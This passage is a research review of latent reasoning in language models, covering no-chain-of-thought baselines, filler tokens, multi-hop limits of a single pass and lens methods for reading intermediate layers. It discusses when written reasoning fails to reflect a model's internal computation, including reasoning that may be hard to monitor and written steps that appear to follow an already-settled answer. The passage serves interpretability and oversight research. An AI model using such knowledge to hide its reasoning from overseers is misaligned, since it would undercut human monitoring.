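Some models write out reasoning even when told not to, which makes them look better at unwritten reasoning than they are. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore measures two baselines for each of 29 models with public weights. In the requested baseline, the model is told to give only its final answer. In the forced baseline, a cap on output length leaves little room for anything but the answer. The cap is 64 tokens on one set of questions with long answers.

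### Arithmetic without written steps

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on 1,000 expressions with five to seven nested arithmetic operations and 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt began with ten examples that showed only questions and answers, and the model then had to answer immediately. In a second condition, the prompt also counted from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. These filler tokens are the same for every problem, so they carry no information about any particular problem.

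| Model | Nested arithmetic, without / with filler | Multiplication, without / with filler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 99.9% | 98.5% / 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 91.7% | 65.7% / 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% / 61.7% | 96.0% / 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% / 57.0% | 71.8% / 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% / 32.7% | 70.6% / 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% / 26.2% | 33.2% / 30.9% |
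| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% / 9.7% | 69.6% / 69.2% |

The results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are less certain than the others. Their APIs don't let a researcher write the start of the model's reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this restriction may have introduced selection effects.

The number of steps a person would write down poorly predicts what a model can do without writing reasoning. Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper requires working out 16 single-digit products and adding them up, yet Qwen3-235B got about 70% of these problems right without writing any steps. It got only 11% of the nested expressions right, though they have at most seven operations.

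If GPT-5.5 wrote out its reasoning on one of these expressions, a correct forced answer would be almost no evidence of whether it had an estimate when the reasoning was cut off, because it could have solved the problem from the question alone. Studies of forced answers mostly use much smaller models on harder problems. For instance, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on Datta and colleagues' numerical problems fell by 60 percentage points when it had to answer without reasoning, so it could not have derived most of its later answers from the question alone.

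### What filler tokens add

Adding filler before the answer tests whether a model can use the extra positions when the words there don't help. In early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than when they answered directly, according to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024).

Several newer models do benefit from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler (dots, numbers or letters) between the question and the answer for two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They report these accuracies without and with filler.

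| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | the age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% / 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% / 24% | 27% / 36% |
| Letter of a name | the last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% / 70% | 69% / 75% |
| System of equations | several variables, each defined by an earlier one | 31% / 61% | 18% / 36% |

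Filler placed before the question did not help on these tasks, and scrambled sequences helped less than ordered ones. The gains also appeared in Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when Brauer and colleagues left its thinking section empty. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 31% to 46%.

Repeating the question can work about as well as adding filler. In tests from late 2025 on roughly 900 competition mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45% correctly with neither filler nor repetition, and 51% with either one. Repetition has the advantage that every word in the second copy can attend to the whole question, while early words in the first copy can't attend to later ones.

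A gain from filler doesn't prove that the model used the filler positions to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues stopped Qwen3-235B's filler tokens from attending to anything before them, so nothing computed there could depend on the question. The gain remained on multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples. They suggest that the filler may have helped by redistributing attention or shifting positions. Filler can also change the form of the answer. Using lists of animals or fruits as filler reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication to nearly zero, because the model wrote long responses instead of short answers.

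A cue is a little like filler, because its words don't depend on the problem and it gives the model extra positions before the answer. Cues of different lengths may therefore differ in how much the model can work out, as well as in what they prompt it to do. This could explain a small part of the disagreement that Mo and colleagues found between cues, although their cues were much shorter than the 50 to 500 items of filler that produced most of these gains.

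### Arithmetic at the last token

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) investigated where in the prompt and at which layers a model does arithmetic when it answers immediately. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and can answer problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 with a single token. They removed parts of the computation until accuracy collapsed, to find the minimum computation the model needs.

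They used two interventions. Context-aware mean ablation makes the tokens wait before they take in information from one another. Consider the token 20 in 42 + 20 − 15. In the ordinary model, its vector can begin to absorb information about 42 from the first layer. Mamidanna and colleagues replace the vector it has after L layers with an average:

x̃ₜ = E[ xₜ after L layers, over prompts that have the same token at position t ].

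Here the average covers many prompts of the form A + B − C, where B is always 20 and the other numbers are random. It keeps what these prompts have in common, such as 20 being the second number in a three-number problem, but removes everything specific to 42.

The other intervention, attention-based peeking, restricts attention in the layers after the wait. Every token except the last can attend only to itself and the beginning-of-text marker. The last token can attend to all the others for a few layers, then only to itself and the marker.

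On problems of the form A + B + C, blocking information flow between tokens for the first 15 layers barely reduced accuracy, but blocking it for one more layer made accuracy collapse. The last token then needed information from the other tokens in only two layers, and the calculation could be finished at that token alone in the remaining 15. With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. That share was 94% for A + B − C, 71% for the product of two numbers, and 31% for A − B + C, although the full model solved only 30% of the A − B + C problems.

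In the reduced model, the position of the second number never receives information about the first, so it can't hold their sum. Only the last token can combine them. If the full model works the same way, it doesn't keep a running total as it reads, and it would compute a forced answer to such a problem for the first time at the last token of the cue.

Further checks suggest that the full model works in a similar way. When Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last token from reading the others at the sixteenth layer and changed nothing else, accuracy fell sharply on every task. They also identified three attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that the last token uses to read the three numbers, one head for each. But a head that reads the position of 20 could pick up a partial sum there along with the 20, and stopping the last token from reading at the sixteenth layer would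 block both. The experiments therefore show that the model doesn't need to add in advance, but they don't rule out that it sometimes does.

The result extended to questions such as "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:", the format closest to a forced answer, where the reduced model kept every correct answer. It kept almost none when the same sum appeared in a word problem about cookies (0.5%) or in a line of Python code (0.1%). In those prompts, the earlier tokens evidently have to exchange information before the last one reads them, perhaps only to establish which number belongs to whom. Most written reasoning is more like the word problem than the bare sum. Two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, had to start transferring information earlier and continue for longer, and their reduced versions kept only 44–79% of the correct answers.

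Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that training explains the delay. Training rewards predicting the next token at every position, so it does little to reinforce computing a subtotal that only matters several tokens later.

### Preparing parts of an answer in advance

Experiments with filler give the best evidence that a model can also start work before it has to answer. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), DeepSeek V3 has to recall both numbers and sum them. Brauer and colleagues decoded the residual stream at ten filler dots between the question and the answer. The first number typically appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared only in the last layers, immediately before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, it had usually still found both numbers but not their sum.

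To check whether the model uses what it stores at the dots, they took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. In each pair, they replaced the keys and values at one question's 100 dots with those from its partner. The partner's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. A similar replacement on the equations, where the model has to calculate the stored value, raised the partner's answer from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it in only 6% of pairs. The stored values influence the answer but rarely determine it by themselves.

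So DeepSeek V3 prepares the components of a sum early and adds them late. This is partly consistent with *All for One*, where the addition also happens late. It also fits Merin's finding that Qwen2.5-7B identified a city's country while reading, but went back to the original digits for arithmetic. Recall may be easier to do early. A model can look up facts about a city as soon as it reads the name, and those facts help predict many possible continuations, whereas the sum of two numbers is useful only if someone asks for it.

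The prompts with dots may encourage more preparation than ordinary reasoning does. They began with five solved examples that also contained dots, so the model could tell that an answer would follow. When a model reasons freely, its next token usually belongs to another step of the reasoning. Brauer and colleagues compared the two situations on the equations and found that the intermediate values were spread across the whole stretch of dots, whereas in written reasoning each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They describe this as a visual comparison on one task, but it agrees with Kudo and colleagues' finding that models work out values as they write. A model interrupted in the middle of its reasoning may therefore have prepared only the next line.

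### How a chain of facts fits into one pass

Questions that combine several facts make it easier to see how a single pass can fail. "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" requires two facts, or hops. The model has to get from the song to Stevie Wonder, and from Stevie Wonder to his mother. In the notation of *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), each hop applies a relation r to an entity e, so that

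e₁ = r₀(e₀) and e₂ = r₁(e₁).

Here e₀ is the song, e₂ is the answer, and e₁, the singer, is the bridge entity, which the model never writes.

Brauer and colleagues summarize experiments by Eden Biran and others in which the bridge entity emerged in early layers and the second fact in later ones. The order matters because a standard transformer passes through its layers only once. If the model identifies Stevie Wonder too late, the layers that could have supplied his mother's name may already have run. Biran's team tested this explanation by inserting a vector from a late layer at an earlier one, so the model could process it again. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

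A model can also have too few layers to finish a chain of reasoning steps, even when it starts promptly. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes work in which certain tasks required a minimum number of layers, and shallower models stopped before completing the chain. It also reports that some transformers still struggle to chain more than one step reliably after such corrections.

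The way a model learned its facts, as well as its depth, can limit what it works out without writing reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts through fine-tuning. They failed to combine two invented facts without writing the intermediate step, but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. The models had the same number of layers in both cases, so depth can't explain the difference.

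*Physics of Language Models* (2026) examines how the ability develops in training, using questions about a person born in the same year as someone else. Every model was at least 99.1% accurate when the question required only one fact. When it required two, only the largest models, with eight billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing. Chains of thought are often much longer than that, so a model of this size may be even worse at combining distant facts in response to a cue.

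Larger models do much better. Brauer and colleagues cite tests in which Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of three-hop questions correctly when it answered immediately and 34% after filler that counted to 300. Filler also raised its accuracy on two-hop questions from 46% to 60%. No model tested did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

GPT-6 Astra has since passed that point. In September 2026, Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts, running each at least 20 times and telling the models to give the answer in their first token. One question starts from the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name. The model must count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Longer versions add steps by describing Belgrade only as the last national capital down the Danube, then the Danube only as the longest river through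 Ulm, and then Ulm only as Albert Einstein's birthplace.

| The question names | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The API reported no reasoning tokens in any run. However, the number of hops may overstate the number of internal steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* notes that it is unclear whether models resolve hops one at a time or learn some combinations as a single relation.

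*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the same ability by how long tasks take people. It estimates that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra can complete half of the tasks that take a person a certain time, probably 15–40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

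One proposed explanation is looping, in which a model passes its vectors through the same layers more than once. Subramani takes Astra to be a looped transformer and suggests that looping gives it several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Biran's team produced a similar effect by moving vectors from later layers back to earlier ones. Sify's report on an article by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka is more cautious, saying that Astra may use looping but that nobody has publicly confirmed that looping is what makes its reasoning hard to monitor.

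### The limit on a single pass

Each step that depends on an earlier one uses up some of a model's layers, so the model can do only a limited number of these steps in a row before it writes a token. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes theoretical work that formalizes this limit.

The theory applies only to inherently serial problems, where no shortcut avoids the sequence of steps. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs takes only three rounds, so the problem needs less depth than it seems to. Keeping track of a changing state, such as which cup hides a ball after a series of swaps, is harder to shorten. The problem must also be long enough. A model may follow the ball through five swaps and fail at 500, and the theory doesn't predict where between those numbers it will start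 to fail. Finally, the number of layers must stay fixed. Running through a 36-layer model's layers twice would give it a depth of 72, which is still finite.

Filler, like a cue, adds positions but no layers, so it doesn't raise this limit. DeepSeek V3 must therefore have improved on the equations by making better use of the layers it already had.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures how many steps models manage in practice, using a graph in which several separate paths lead away from one starting point. The model is given a target at the end of one path and must name the first node on the way there. Nothing near the start indicates which path is correct, so the model has to trace the whole path before its first output. Ashuach and colleagues report that models fine-tuned only on the answers to a task of this kind solved just a few steps. Models trained with a method that also supervised the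 intermediate steps solved at least five times as many. The earlier results therefore reflected how the models had learned the task more than what their architecture allows.

### What a forced answer can contain

When a model usually solves a problem without writing anything, it could work out the answer after the cue at every cut, including the first. But it could also have worked out the answer while reading the question and kept it, so this ability doesn't show that the forced answer came from new computation.

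When a model almost never solves the problem from the question alone but answers correctly after half of its reasoning, the answer must depend on something the prefix added. On the questions about Belgrade, for example, Sol was never right when it had to start from Einstein, but was right 30% of the time when the text already included Belgrade. A chain of thought that had reached Belgrade would help in a similar way, and the model could still work out the rest after the cue.

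The relevant baseline is therefore how well the model can solve the part of the problem that remains at the cut. In the earlier example, a model that has written 147 only has to divide by 3, so its ability to solve the full expression at once hardly matters. A researcher could give the model the remaining steps as a separate question, with the same cue and no reasoning. If the model solved them 40% of the time but its forced answers were right 90% of the time, the prefix must have contributed more than the premises in the new question.

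Such a comparison needs results for individual questions. A model that solves 31% of a set immediately may solve some questions every time and others never, so the average can't show whether it could have given a particular answer immediately. Subramani's repeated runs of each prompt are more useful. The conditions must also match. Most of the measurements above used prompts with solved examples, which a model interrupted in its reasoning doesn't have. On multiple-choice questions, the model may also guess correctly by luck.

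An answer that clearly depends on the prefix may still not have been a stored estimate. The model may have used intermediate results written in the text, or something it had computed at the prefix tokens but not written down. The limit on depth can't distinguish these possibilities by itself, because it applies to all the computation between the text and the answer, including any done before the cue. If the answer takes more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform on the written text, neither a stored estimate nor fresh inference could have produced it reliably. If the layers can perform all the steps, the model could have done them before the cue, after it, or some before and some after.

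## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

A forced answer always includes whatever the model computes while processing the cue. A lens can avoid this because it turns a single layer's state into a prediction over the vocabulary without adding words to the text. Researchers can use a lens to read the model's state at the last token before a cue, or to follow a prediction from layer to layer at the point where the model answers. The meaning of the reading depends heavily on the type of lens.

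### The logit lens

A transformer normally turns its residual stream into token scores only once, after the last layer. It normalizes the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this last step to the earlier layers of GPT-2 as well. The method became known as the logit lens:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · Norm(h_ℓ) ),

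where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes the result as what the model would choose if it had to commit at that layer. The final vector is h_ℓ plus the updates from all later layers, and the logit lens sets those updates to zero.

Take a 32-layer model that has just read "147 / 3 =" and has a vocabulary of only three tokens. With some invented scores, the lens might give these readings:

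| After layer | Score of 147 | Score of 50 | Score of 49 | Probability of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 21% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 24 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 32 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 95% |

The figure for layer 16 is e^1.5 / (e^2 + e^1 + e^1.5) = 0.31. The leading token changes from 147 to 49 between layers 16 and 24. nostalgebraist found that the readings in GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the final answer, much as they do here.

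The logit lens relies on earlier layers representing tokens in the same way as the last one. If layer 16 encoded 49 along a different direction, which later layers then converted, the table would show a low probability for 49 even though the layer contained that information. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that such failures are common. The lens produced few sensible predictions for the GPT-Neo models. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read, which in the example would be the equals sign.

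Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens is biased. Averaged over many texts, it gives some tokens far more probability than the model's output does, and others far less. They measured this gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, it was 0.0068 bits between the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested, which have 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

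They argue that this bias rules out treating the layers' predictions as a belief that is updated on new evidence. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because anyone who knew the direction could bet against the agent and win on average. This is the martingale property, which Zhou and colleagues applied to the probability that the model eventually answers correctly. Logit-lens readings violate it, because anyone who knows which tokens the lens underrates can predict that the probability of those tokens will rise in later layers.

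### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to learn a correction for each layer. The tuned lens first passes the state through an affine map, which is a matrix A_ℓ plus a constant vector b_ℓ, and then applies the logit lens:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens( A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ ).

The model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q_ℓ:

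KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) = Σ_v p(v) · log[ p(v) / q_ℓ(v) ].

In the example, the reading after layer 16 is about 1.4 bits from the final distribution, and training would adjust the map to reduce this gap over many texts. The training targets are the model's own outputs, not the right answers. Belrose and colleagues trained each map for 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens, or about 66 million tokens in total.

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the text better at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Belrose and colleagues then checked whether it relies on the same features as the model. In Pythia-410M, they found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output, and replaced the model's value along each direction with its average. The directions with the largest effect on the lens's output also tended to have the largest effect on the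 model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens's output but a small effect on the model's.

These checks cover ordinary next-token prediction in models that are several years old. They support the lens as a description of what the model will probably output. That is also its main weakness for identifying a current belief, because training pushes the map to use anything in the state that correlates with the final output, whether or not the model has used it yet.

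Suppose that after layer 16 the state represents 147 and the need to divide by 3, but not the quotient. The lens's affine map may have learned that states with these two features usually lead to numbers near 50, and so raise the scores of 49 and 50. This would look like a weak early preference in the model, but it would come from the lens. The map could learn such rough associations but not division in general, because an affine map mostly adds up the contributions of separate features.

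In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), the texts came from a random process whose true next-token probabilities were known. Tuned-lens readings from the middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's own output was, even though the lens had been trained only to match that output. The middle layers may have held a better estimate that later layers distorted, or the lens may have done some of the estimating itself.

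A reading can also carry information that has little to do with the model's answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three vision-language models an image and asked whether it contained a particular object. They tracked the tuned lens's scores for the top two tokens, essentially yes and no, across all the layers. Classifiers trained on these scores alone recovered much of what the residual stream held about the image, including details that weren't part of the question. Decoding a value from lens readings therefore does not by itself show that the model prefers it as an answer.

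### Intermediate results that a tuned lens skips

The strongest recent evidence on this problem comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which compared three lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. The comparison used six kinds of prompt that require an unspoken intermediate step. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider. The tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output and recovered fewer of the intermediate concepts than the plain logit lens did.

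It recovered almost none on two of the six kinds, where the next token was just a full stop or a line break. Researchers usually interrupt reasoning at the end of a sentence or paragraph, where the next token is similarly uninformative, so a tuned lens is likely to miss a stored answer there.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect. The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, so the lens mostly predicted tokens that are common in general.

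Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, replaces the trained map with a measured one:

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) ).

The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change in the state at layer ℓ affects the final-layer state at the current token and all later ones, averaged over these positions and about a thousand texts. A high score for 49 therefore means that such a state tends to make the model write 49 at some point, not necessarily as the next token. This suits the question about forced answers better, because the model would usually have to write several other tokens before it could write a stored estimate.

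The Jacobian lens recovered the most intermediates on all six kinds of prompt, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. It covers only concepts that are single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". In the LessWrong post *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, its median rank was about 400 at its best settings, roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, also on LessWrong, is much more positive but notes that the method finds which variables are present and reveals little about how the model computes them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* applies the lens to Olmo-3-7B and likewise treats the readings only as descriptions, not as evidence that the model uses the information.

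For other purposes, the choice between the logit and tuned lenses makes little difference. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used readings from every layer to predict whether a model's answers to trivia questions were right. For Llama 3 8B, these predictions were 78.2% accurate with the logit lens and 77.9% with the tuned lens, compared with 69.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found little change when it swapped one lens for the other on yes-or-no questions. In *LatentLens* (2026), which reads the states of image tokens, the tuned lens was worse than the logit lens for three of four model pairs and 1.8 percentage points better for the fourth.

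### How a prediction forms across layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four older models and concluded that the models' early layers make guesses that later layers refine. On unfinished Wikipedia passages, Pythia-6.9B's top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these early predictions.

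Gurnee and colleagues' finding about the constant b_ℓ suggests another explanation. A lens that ignored its input would do best by always predicting the average distribution, so its top prediction would always be a very common token. Gupta and colleagues found that the lens's average probabilities at early layers closely matched the model's average output. A lens that ignored its input would produce the same match, though they take it as a sign that the lens is accurate.

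They also retrained the lens with the token "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight, and it was still one of the most frequent early predictions. This is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. But even if the early guesses do come from the model, guessing "the" because it is a common word is hardly a belief about an answer.

Their results on multiple-choice questions are more relevant. In the first half of the layers, the valid options (A to D for MMLU) rose to the top of the ranking. In the second half, the leading option kept changing, with some preference for A around the middle. When the model had to label a text's sentiment as positive or negative, "positive" led on average until the last layer. Predictions from these middle layers apparently reflected the kind of answer required, but not yet the model's final choice.

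To check this without a lens, Gupta and colleagues took the state from a sentiment question and inserted it while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still replied with a letter from A to D when they inserted the state in an early layer, but replied "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a late layer. The layer where the behaviour changed matched the lens's estimate in three of the four models. The exception was Llama3-8B, where the lens kept ranking "neutral" highly although it was not an option.

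When an answer has several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token takes the most layers to predict. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token fact typically reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has written "New", the remaining tokens are easier to predict. A lens reading taken at a later token of a forced answer could therefore make the whole answer look settled at a much earlier layer than it was.

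### Stopping at an early layer

If a prediction has already settled by layer 20, the remaining layers may be unnecessary. In layer early exit, the model takes its prediction from an intermediate layer and skips the rest. This reduces the computation for a single token, whereas reasoning early exit avoids generating whole tokens. Schuster and colleagues' *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) is a well-known layer early exit method. Belrose and colleagues explain that such methods rely on easy inputs needing fewer layers than hard ones. They add that Schuster and colleagues' method requires changes to training, so it can't be used to study an existing model.

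They propose a related measure, prediction depth, which is the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. It corresponds to Datta and colleagues' last switch, but tracks changes across layers instead of sentences. In the invented example, the last change comes between layers 16 and 24. Pythia-12B's answers to questions with greater prediction depth also tended to stabilize later in training. The correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66.

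An early layer's prediction is sometimes more accurate than the final one. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts containing examples with wrong answers. Predictions from early layers were often less affected by these examples than the final output was. Belrose and colleagues reproduced this on a sentence-comparison task with BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models. Accuracy peaked in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

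The last layer of these models predicts text, and after several wrong examples the most likely next text is another wrong answer. The later layers may have added information about which answer fits the prompt, without changing any estimate of what is true. If so, the output no longer matches the model's best estimate, which is a different failure from guessing or from believing the right answer and then revising that belief.

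In the multiple-choice experiments, the switching among A to D looks more like an unfinished computation than a revised belief. If an option leads in layer 18 because of a general bias towards A, its lead isn't a conclusion about the question. To treat an early guess as a belief that the model later revised, researchers would need evidence that the model used it for something, such as working out a further result, and a ranking alone doesn't provide this. *PatchLens* notes that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that the information they rely on may never appear as a top token.

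Later tokens can also use an early guess that subsequent layers replaced. At layer 19, they can attend to each earlier token's state as it was after layer 18, even if layers 19 to 32 changed that state. A cue could therefore draw on a candidate that the model no longer favoured at the end of the prefix.

### Before the cue and at the answer position

Suppose that in the earlier example, (17 × 6 + 45) / 3, the model is cut off just after writing 102 and its forced answer is 49. Two operations remain at that point, so there is an intermediate result, 147, to look for with a lens. The hypotheses predict different readings at the last token of the prefix and at the answer position, which is the last token of the cue.

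| Hypothesis | Last token before the cue | Answer position |
|---|---|---|
| Stored estimate | 49 ranks high | 49 appears without 147 appearing first |
| Fresh inference | 102 may appear, but neither 147 nor 49 | 147 appears in earlier layers and 49 in later ones |
| Placeholder | no settled candidate | a default such as 0 or a copied 102, or no clear leader until the last layers |

Only the reading taken before the cue is unaffected by it. If 49 ranked higher in that reading than the premises could explain, the answer would already have been present in the model. Failing to find 49 would be much weaker evidence that it was absent, as with any decoder. With a logit or tuned lens, we should expect 49 to rank low anyway, because the model's next token would have been the start of another sentence.

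At the answer position, the last layer always shows the reply, because a logit lens applied there gives the model's ordinary output. The order in which values appear in earlier layers is more informative. Timing can also rule out copying, because each layer can read only what lower layers produced at the prefix tokens. If 49 appeared at the answer position by layer 15 but nowhere in the prefix before layer 20, the model could not have copied it from the prefix, assuming the lens detects 49 equally well in both places. A late appearance is harder to interpret, because the model may have looked up a stored 49 in a late layer.

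The clearest reading at an answer position comes from Gurnee and colleagues. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly with 49. At the last token, the Jacobian lens showed 21 reaching the top rank first, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Fresh inference would produce this pattern. But the prompt contained no reasoning and the expression was complete only at the end, so the model had little chance to compute the answer earlier. The same reading after a cue, with the expression many tokens back, would be more informative.

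In another experiment, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", which the model then wrote. The model could have made that choice at the colon, so this doesn't establish that it had chosen soccer when it was told to think of a sport.

Another result suggests that readings before a cue can work in principle, because the model had an answer available while it was writing something unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers, before showing the rest of the word in the last layers.

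However, the model had been told to work on the sum, and models seem to make results available in this form mainly when the task calls for them. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage with lines of the right length, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readings across the prompt. When it had to say how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared at twenty positions. A model interrupted mid-reasoning might therefore hold 102 and a plan for the next step without yet having 49 in any form a lens could find.

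### Comparing lens readings with the written reasoning

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, come closest to a large-scale study of readings taken before a cue. They tested nine models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each reasoning step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token, and counted the model as committed to the answer if that probability was above 0.3. They also recorded whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text.

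Their main measure is the share of steps on which these two yes-or-no labels agree:

alignment = (1/T) · Σ_t [ committed at step t = answer has appeared by step t ],

where T is the number of steps and the bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. If a trace has ten steps, the lens crosses 0.3 at step 4 and the answer appears in the text at step 8, the labels differ on steps 4 to 7 and the alignment is 60%. It would also be 60% if the text reached the answer at step 4 and the lens at step 8, so the measure alone doesn't show which came first.

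The average was 61.9%. The next table averages their results over the nine models for each set of problems.

| Problems | Average alignment | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 78% | 70–81% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 75% | 51–90% |
| Logical deduction | 72% | 49–87% |
| PrOntoQA (formal logic) | 68% | 50–91% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 53–74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 52% | 13–92% |
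| ProsQA (finding a path in a graph) | 27% | 4–37% |

On MMLU-Pro, four models scored about 90% and the other five between 13% and 25%. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 were among the four high scorers, while the 14-billion version was among the low scorers. Similar models are unlikely to differ this much in when they settle on an answer, so the cause may be how they format their answers. The overall average is also less certain than its three-digit precision implies. When Li and colleagues varied the threshold for eight of the models, the average stayed at about 56%, but their main results for the same eight average 63%.

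Both labels have weaknesses. The text label depends only on whether the answer's wording appears, so if the answer were 6, a first line containing "17 × 6" could count as having reached it. The lens label is based only on the correct answer, so a model that settled early on a wrong answer would count as uncommitted throughout. If the right answer also never appeared in that model's text, the two labels would agree at every step.

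Tracking only one answer also makes it hard to distinguish commitment to that answer from a general preference for its letter. In one GPQA trace, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option, B, a probability of at least 0.89 at every step, while its written calculation led to a value that matched none of the options. Li and colleagues comment that the model "knows" the answer. But a model that favored B on most questions would show the same high probability whenever B was correct, and Gupta and colleagues found such preferences in the middle layers of every model they tested. Measuring the probability of B on questions where B is wrong would help distinguish commitment from preference.

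The ProsQA results raise a similar doubt. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a probability above 0.8 for the correct answer from the first step and then wrote more than 30 further steps. Yet when Li and colleagues had models answer ProsQA questions without reasoning, accuracy was near zero. One written step may have been enough to find the path. The answers are also invented words from the problem, such as "impus", so the lens may partly reflect which of these words the model had been reading about or was about to write. In Han and colleagues' puzzles, a decoder could easily pick up the next name instead of the final answer. A probability that stays high for many steps is harder to explain this way.

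### What the disagreements consist of

Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping types. They call the largest type, at 58%, confabulated steps, and describe these as text written after the model had already committed to an answer. But their definition requires only that the two labels disagree and that the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02, so it would also include a step where the probability stays near zero after the answer has appeared in the text.

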